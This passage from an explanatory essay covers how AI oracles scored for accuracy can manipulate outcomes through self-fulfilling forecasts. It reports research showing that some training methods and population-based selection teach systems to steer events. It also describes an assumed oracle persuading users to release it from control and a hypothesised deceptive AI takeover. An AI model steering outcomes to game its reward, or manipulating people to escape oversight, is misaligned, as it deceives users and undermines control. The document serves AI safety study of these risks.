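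Hudson's solution uses two oracles and scores each by how much more accurate it is than the other. Neither gains an advantage by making the outcome more predictable, because that helps both equally. The manager believes the more favourable forecast for each project. Suppose both oracles give A a 20% chance, so that the manager chooses B. If one of them switches to the honest 50%, the manager chooses A. The honest oracle's expected loss is then 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so switching raises the honest oracle's expected score from 0 to 0.09. Dishonest forecasts that lead to the worse project are therefore never an equilibrium. The oracles also can't benefit from colluding, since one's gain is always the other's loss.

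Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that predicted the results of eight possible actions. The training deliberately included each prediction's effect on the decision. With ordinary scores, the networks predicted the chosen actions most accurately, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early improvement. They had learned to steer the decision maker towards predictable actions, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competitive scores, both accuracy and results kept improving. Training with competitive scores also removed most of the steering from networks that had already learned it.

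The proof assumes that both oracles know the true probabilities. The experiment relaxed this assumption by randomly switching off parts of the network to produce two different predictions, and the method still worked. But Hudson built the steering into the training, so the experiment doesn't show whether a system would learn to steer on its own.

### When several forecasts would come true

If there are several fixed points, honesty alone doesn't determine which one an oracle should report. In the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% were all exactly right. The table shows the scores for these and two other forecasts.

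| Forecast of a run | Probability of a run | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

An oracle that minimizes squared loss announces that a bank run is certain and so almost guarantees one. It would do this only because a run is slightly more predictable than calm, not because it has any goal involving banks. A small change in how depositors react could make it forecast calm instead.

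An oracle restricted to fixed points would never choose 60%, because *G* is convex and therefore highest at one of the extremes. Squared loss and log loss give 10% and 90% the same score, but the exponential rule favours 90% because its *G* always rises with *p*. A newspaper could apply the exponential rule to the event "no run" instead, and the oracle would then favour 10%. This works only if the designer knows in advance which outcome is better.

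Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad. *Predicting perverse donors* points out that we can expect events to turn out roughly as they would have without a forecast only if the forecast doesn't change behaviour much. Suppose donors would give a charity £1,000 without a forecast, but if an AI publishes one, they give £1 more than it predicts, up to the £1 million they own. The only correct forecast is then £1 million, even though the donors never deviate from a forecast by more than £1. If they always gave £1 less than predicted, the only correct forecast would be zero.

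The charity would welcome £1 million in donations, but the same mechanism could lead to a disaster. Armstrong argues that the danger depends on whether strange predictions are more self-confirming than ordinary ones, and whether the AI can explore strange possibilities well enough to find them. A system that only extends patterns in past data would have great difficulty meeting the second condition, because those data contain no examples of people reacting to such a forecast. A system that can model how people would respond to something new would have less difficulty.

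Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a company that builds a general prediction machine, and the worry that the machine will create self-fulfilling prophecies. Readers have disagreed about whether the machine would have to search for such prophecies to create them. Suppose one user often does whatever the machine predicts. Its predictions make the user's behaviour more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and the behaviour becomes more regular still, until they reach a fixed point that neither was searching for.

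A machine might not need a detailed model of itself either. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* considers a machine whose only information about itself is that its predictions always seem to come true. If it chooses its prediction before working out what will happen, it will conclude that the prediction comes true, whatever it is.

### Training that steers and training that settles

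All these calculations assume that the oracle accounts for its report's effect on events and chooses the report with the best expected score. Researchers disagree about whether AI training produces such a system.

Most neural networks learn by *gradient descent*, which adjusts the network a little after each example to reduce its loss on that example. Suppose the school's oracle learns this way from squared loss. After each outcome *y*, it moves its forecast by a small multiple of *y* − *p*. On average the outcome is *g*(*p*), so the average move is a multiple of

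*g*(*p*) − *p* = 0.2 − 0.5*p*.

When the oracle forecasts 30%, 35% of students drop out, so the forecast tends to rise. It stops moving, on average, at 40%. A forecast of 0% would have a lower loss, but the adjustments don't steer the oracle there because each one treats the outcome as fixed. Programmers call this a *stop-gradient*, after an instruction that makes software ignore one path of influence when it calculates an adjustment.

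Treutlein and Hudson use this distinction to sort training methods in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. Ordinary gradient descent on observed outcomes can settle only on fixed points. But *policy gradient* methods, common in reinforcement learning, try out different reports and make the ones that earned higher scores more likely. Since a report can raise its own score by influencing the outcome, these methods push the school's oracle towards 0%. So does *Q-learning*, which estimates the average score of each possible report and picks the one with the highest estimate. The same scoring rule can therefore produce an honest oracle or a manipulative one, depending on the training method.

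A prediction market also produces nearly honest forecasts, but for a different reason. Suppose the school publishes the average forecast of 100 equally weighted traders, each paid by squared loss. When one trader changes their forecast, the average moves by only a hundredth as much, so they gain little from manipulation. In equilibrium, all the traders report about 39.9%.

Treutlein and Hudson consider oracles that settle on fixed points safer, because they report their true beliefs and don't select among fixed points to achieve a goal. That comparison seems right, but settling can still be dangerous. In the bank example, gradient descent moves any forecast below 60% towards 10% and any forecast above 60% towards 90%. An oracle that starts training at 55% therefore ends up calming depositors, while one that starts at 65% ends up causing a panic, even though nobody steered the bank into failure.

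Hudson describes several ways steering could still arise. A network trained by gradient descent might learn to search through possible predictions and compare their expected scores. Developers or markets might keep only the systems that score best. A system trained only on historical data might also behave differently once it can influence outcomes and knows that it can.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests how selection can introduce steering. In its simplest experiment, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes perfectly predictable. Predicting above 0.5 therefore raises the expected squared loss by at least 0.25 in that round but reduces it in the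 next.

Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not take the opportunity and predicted zero. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. This often produced learners that made the sacrifice. Each learner still adjusted only to the current round, but the selection step compared losses after a longer period, when learners that had made the sacrifice faced an easier task.

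In another experiment, a learner played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Krueger and colleagues programmed it to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should always have defected. With Q-learning, it sometimes learned to cooperate with its future self anyway. Programming a system to ignore future rewards may therefore not be enough to prevent steering.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy, *context swapping*, which moves the learners between separate copies of the environment, so a learner that makes its environment more predictable leaves the benefit to another. This worked in both simple tests but failed in a slightly more realistic one, a simulated news service where population-based training had made users' interests drift faster and further. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the result isn't evidence that real news services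 have this effect.

These results suggest that the answer to the dispute depends on the training method. Gradient descent on fixed data doesn't reward steering, but methods that compare the total scores of different reports or systems do. The experiments used very small learners, so they don't show how readily a large language model would learn to steer.

Language models first learn, using log loss, to predict text that people have already written, so their predictions can't change that text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning. If they reward forecasts about events that have already happened, the model still can't increase its reward by influencing those events. But if they publish the forecasts and reward the model according to what happens next, the reward also depends on any effect the forecasts had.

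## An AI oracle scored only when nobody reads its answer

An oracle rewarded for accuracy gains from influencing events only if its answer can affect the events that determine its reward. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer.

They assume the worst about the oracle. At least one of its possible answers would persuade its users to release it from their control, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. The users could remove this incentive by always switching the oracle off before reading anything, but then it would have no incentive to answer correctly either. The counterfactual oracle works as follows:

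1. Someone asks about a measurable quantity *F*, such as a company's profit, and the oracle gives an answer *o*.
2. With a small probability *ε*, a random device hides the answer. No person ever sees it, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule *S*.
3. Otherwise, the oracle gets a fixed reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

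The expected reward is therefore

*ε* · E[*S*(*F*, *o*) | hidden].

When the device hides the answer, *F* can't respond to it, so the reaction function is constant in every scored case. A proper scoring rule then works as it does for weather forecasts. The best answer is the expected value of *F* in a world where nobody reads the answer.

When nobody reads the forecast, a contrarian can't defy it and it can't cause a bank run. Armstrong's charity example also becomes harmless. Without a forecast, the donors would give £1,000, so the counterfactual oracle answers £1,000, and donors who read this answer give £1,001.

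### A hiding rate of 1%

In the earlier school example, a published forecast *p* leads to a dropout rate of 0.2 + 0.5*p*. Suppose that 30% of students drop out if they see no forecast, and that the device hides 1% of forecasts.

| Forecast | Dropout rate if students see it | Expected squared loss if every published forecast counts | Expected squared loss if only the hidden 1% count |
|---|---|---|---|
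| 0% | 20% | 0.200 | 0.0030 |
| 30% | 35% | 0.230 | 0.0021 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.240 | 0.0022 |

The oracle does best by reporting 0% under ordinary scoring and 30%, the true rate among students who see no forecast, under counterfactual scoring.

This method leaves the oracle short of training data, because only about 100 of 10,000 students provide an outcome it can learn from. The dropout rate in a sample of 100 typically differs from the true rate by about 4.6 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points in a sample of 10,000. The school would need a million students to get the smaller error. For a presidential election held every four years, the device would hide a forecast about once in 400 years.

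Hiding answers more often provides more data but leaves more people without an answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that users can ask many questions at once and use a single random draw to decide whether to hide all the answers, so each hidden batch produces many scores.

### Wrong for the people who read it

The students who see a forecast of 30% drop out at a rate of 35%. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this error with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the profits were 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If the public saw it, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast therefore earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6, and the correct public forecast would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published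 ones.

The oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer, and how useful that is depends on why people ask. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants the answer to prove false, because the warning should lead people to prevent the harm. That person needs to know what would happen without the warning. But farmers deciding how much wheat to plant need to know the price after everyone has read the forecast, and the $9 forecast in the earlier wheat example was right only if the ministry kept it secret.

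The same work describes a version in which the system computes its answer using a model of a world where nobody reads that answer. No real answers have to be hidden, so none are wasted, but the forecast depends on how well the model represents that imaginary world.

The design also limits the questions to those whose outcomes will be observed even when the answer is hidden. If someone asks whether a medical treatment will work and the device hides the answer, doctors still have to test the treatment, or the automatic system will have no result to score the answer against.

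### What the rare hidden cases teach

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai (2019) describes the design in machine learning terms. Each hidden answer is a training example, and the system keeps learning from a random sample of the questions it faces. Dai also mentions that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had described the idea under the name "counterfactual oversight".

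The proof identifies the answer that earns the most reward on the current question, but training may produce a system that pursues a slightly different goal. Suppose the school's oracle has learned to reduce its total error over all future questions. It can't tell whether the device will hide its current answer, but people will read it 99% of the time. Reporting 0% instead of 30% raises its expected loss on this question by only 0.0009, so even a small benefit on later questions would make the lie worthwhile.

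One reply is that training doesn't reward such a benefit. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues support this for ordinary gradient descent but not for selection among several learners. Hiding answers therefore isn't enough if developers also keep whichever version performs best over time.

### Other forecasters and copies

Users who don't get to read an answer will be tempted to ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this, because the oracle's best first answer would then forecast a world in which people read the second answer.

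Suppose two identical oracles forecast each student. Each forecast has an independent 1% chance of being hidden, and the student sees any forecast that isn't. When one oracle's forecast is hidden and therefore scored, the student still sees the other's 99% of the time. If each oracle takes the other's forecast as given, the feedback loop returns and they settle at 39.8%, close to the public fixed point of 40%.

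The result is worse if each oracle treats its own answer as evidence of what its copy will say, as in evidential decision theory. Lowering the shared forecast then appears to make dropping out rarer and more predictable, so the best report is again 0%. Using a single random draw to decide whether to hide all the oracles' answers would solve both problems and restore the forecast of 30%.

But sharing a draw requires control over every forecaster whose answers people might read. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) questions whether an oracle could be the only one of its kind, since building one is evidence that others can be built. Hiding the answer also doesn't help if the environment runs the oracle's program, as Scriven's chooser did in effect, because the environment can then work out the answer and react to it.

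### Asking for a world without the forecast

A language model trained on old text can make new forecasts without anyone scoring them. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider how such a model would handle its own influence. Training gave it no reason either to account for that influence or to ignore it, because its predictions never affected the training text, and the text contains no case in which a prediction should have had an effect and didn't. Whether the model accounts for its influence when people will read its forecast therefore depends on how it generalizes.

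Users can't rely on rejecting forecasts they dislike. If a trusted model predicts that a share price will fall, each shareholder is better off selling, even if all of them would prefer a rise.

Users could instead describe a world in which nobody reads the model's output and ask what happens there. But people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model may infer a strange cause, such as a deceptive AI having already taken over. It would then predict what that AI would write, which could be dangerous to read.

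A random draw makes a world where nobody reads the answer less strange. The users commit to ignoring the output if a random number generator gives a certain result, then ask the model to assume that it did. This helps only if the result isn't too unlikely. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to there being a hidden AI that would fake the result. If the result has a 1% chance of occurring without faking, assuming it raises the probability of the hidden AI to about 1%. If that chance is one in a million, the probability of the hidden AI rises to 99%.

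Another problem is that a second AI might predict what the first one would have written, and people might act on that prediction. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think users probably have to ask about worlds with no powerful AI systems. They are "generally pessimistic" about asking the model to assume that people ignore its output.

Another proposal is to ask only about the past, which a prediction can't affect. This limits what users can learn, and a model that treats its own existence as a fact might still predict events that lead to its creation. Ideally, the model would have *consequence-blindness*, never considering how a prediction affects its own chance of being right. But a prediction can influence outcomes through its readers, other AIs or the choice of later questions, and it's unclear whether ordinary training would produce a model that ignores all of these.

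### Forecasts for options that nobody chooses

Users can ask for a conditional forecast for each possible decision instead of hiding a forecast. These forecasts can stay correct after people read them, but only the one for the chosen option is scored.

The example of the manager choosing between two projects showed that an oracle may steer towards the more predictable option. Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a different distortion in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. In a *decision market*, people bet on the result of each option, and the decision maker then uses the prices to choose one. Bets on the rejected options are void.

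Suppose a manager will hire developer A or B, whichever has the higher forecast of finishing on time in a prediction market. The forecasts are 60% for A and 80% for B, and the market pays experts for improving them. An expert believes the true chances are 70% and 80%. If the expert reports honestly, the manager hires B, and the improvement to A's forecast earns nothing. If the expert raises A's forecast to 70% and pushes B's below that, the manager hires A and the expert gets paid. The false forecast for B is never tested because B never does the work.

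To fix this, the manager gives every option some chance of selection and divides each score by that chance. Suppose the manager hires the favourite with probability 95% and the other developer with probability 5%. Improving A's forecast lowers the squared loss by 0.01 when A is hired.

| Expert's report | Chance that A gets the job | Expected score for A | Expected score for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
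| A 70%, B 80% | 5% | 0.05 × 0.01/0.05 = 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| A 70%, B 65% | 95% | 0.95 × 0.01/0.95 = 0.01 | 0.05 × (−0.0225)/0.05 = −0.0225 | −0.0125 |

The chance of selection cancels out, so the expert gains nothing by changing the decision and loses by misreporting B. Chen and colleagues prove that every option needs a positive chance of being selected. If an option has no chance, two experts who disagree only about that option face identical rewards, so no scoring rule can give both of them a strict reason to be honest.

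According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know the decision rule, as long as they trust that every option has some chance of being chosen.

To keep the forecasts honest, the manager must sometimes choose an option that looks worse. The rarer these choices are, the larger the scores must be, so an option with a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen needs scores a million times as large. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad option, and that an AI would need enormous amounts of training data to learn from such rare choices. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explores avoiding random choice by using other forecasters' reports as stand-ins for results that nobody can observe.

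### Two oracles in competition

Hudson's method scores two oracles against each other, which ensures an honest forecast for the best option without random choice. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all options, outcomes and forecasters alike, only those whose scores add up to a constant can do this. An incentive for this kind of honesty is therefore unlikely to arise by accident, so developers have to build it in.

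The guarantee is weaker for rejected options. Suppose project A has a 50% chance of success and project B a 40% chance, and the manager believes the more favourable forecast for each. If one oracle gives B only 20%, the other can claim 51% so that the manager chooses B. The second oracle's squared error is then 0.012 and the first one's is 0.04, so the second gains from exposing the first one's low forecast. But if B's true chance is 25%, a rival has to claim more than 50% to get B chosen, which is further from the truth than 0% is, so even a forecast of 0% goes unpunished.

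A manager who wants honest forecasts for more options can still choose at random. With competing oracles, the random choice only has to include options the manager would accept if they knew the true probabilities, so it can leave out disastrous ones.

Conditional forecasts can also influence the outcome if the options are too vague. In Hudson's example, a professor asks about nearby restaurants without specifying a dish. A forecast that the meal will disappoint could then lead the professor to order something cheap. More detailed options reduce this influence, but their number grows quickly. Hudson shows that the oracles can search them by repeatedly comparing two halves of the list, so a million options take about 20 comparisons.

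### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's *Scientist AI* programme aims to build a predictor with no stake in what its predictions cause. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) acknowledges that even a purely predictive AI could end up choosing among several self-fulfilling prophecies. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) proposes handling this by separating the predictor from the decision to publish its predictions.

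The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data to estimate the probability that Bayes' rule gives each statement, starting from a broad prior. Most text enters the data as a record that someone said something. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's statement that its product is safe counts as evidence that the company made the statement, and whether the product is safe remains a separate question. This is meant to keep the Predictor from imitating the people whose words it learns from.

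No part of training may reward or select a Predictor for the effects its answers would have. Developers can't even choose among saved versions by comparing the versions' errors after release. If developers later observe the effects of published forecasts, they can use those observations only as additional data for a new training run.

The Predictor still has to forecast the effects of publication. Bengio and colleagues treat publishing a number *q* as an action and ask for the probability of the event if the system publishes *q*. The answers for different values of *q* amount to an estimate of the reaction function. Separate code, called the *scaffold*, then looks for a *q* that equals its own answer:

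*q* = *Q*(event | publish *q*).

For the school, this gives 40%, which is correct for students who read it. For the bank, it gives 10%, 60% and 90%, and the scaffold chooses among them by a rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the safest. If no fixed point exists, the scaffold can publish the number with the smallest gap. Under Dawid's rule, even the smallest gap is one half, so withholding the forecast seems better. The scaffold also withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that publishing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

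This approach suits readers better than a counterfactual oracle, but it depends on a good estimate of the reaction function. If the Predictor overestimates the school's dropout rate by five points for every possible forecast, the scaffold publishes 50%, and 45% of students drop out. Existing data may contain few examples of people reacting to such a system. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the data.

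The scaffold doesn't remove the forecast's influence either. When it selects 10% for the bank, that forecast helps keep depositors calm. The scaffold is an improvement because people openly choose the rule for selecting a forecast, instead of leaving the choice to an accuracy reward.

### Can a predictor without a stake still steer?

Bengio and colleagues argue that training gives a system no signal about which influence on the world would reduce its prediction error. This is their reply to the objection that a capable system trained to reduce that error might learn to influence the world anyway. They express the argument as a symmetry. If two possible futures are equally likely under the prior and the past doesn't distinguish them, swapping them should make no difference to training.

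They illustrate the symmetry with a number that moves one step up or down at a time. The chance of a step up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so a predictor with a goal could move the number to +10 by forecasting 75% whenever it is below +10 and 25% whenever it is above.

A predictor that respects the symmetry between left and right can't steer the number to +10, because that requires steps to the right from both −5 and +5. If the predictor favours steps to the right at −5, it must favour steps to the left equally at +5. The symmetry still allows it to steer the number towards zero, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. It also allows it to push the number away from zero on both sides.

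Their safety theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. It sets an upper limit of

*C* · *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any one level of training error, before training favours some Predictors over others, and *C* is the most that training can multiply this share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, and that *C* is small because training doesn't reward the harm. These arguments are about plausibility. No one has measured either number for a real system. The theorem makes the safety question more precise by reducing it to the sizes of *R* and *C*, but most of the uncertainty remains in those two numbers.

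Bengio and colleagues also concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, so inspecting its stated reasons may miss some of those beliefs. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build around the Predictor. *AI Safety* treats the design as one component of a system that still needs independent checks and operational controls throughout.

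The guarantee also covers only a single Predictor. If two newspapers used separate systems to forecast the same bank run, the effect of each forecast would depend on what the other newspaper published. Bengio and colleagues leave such interactions to future work.
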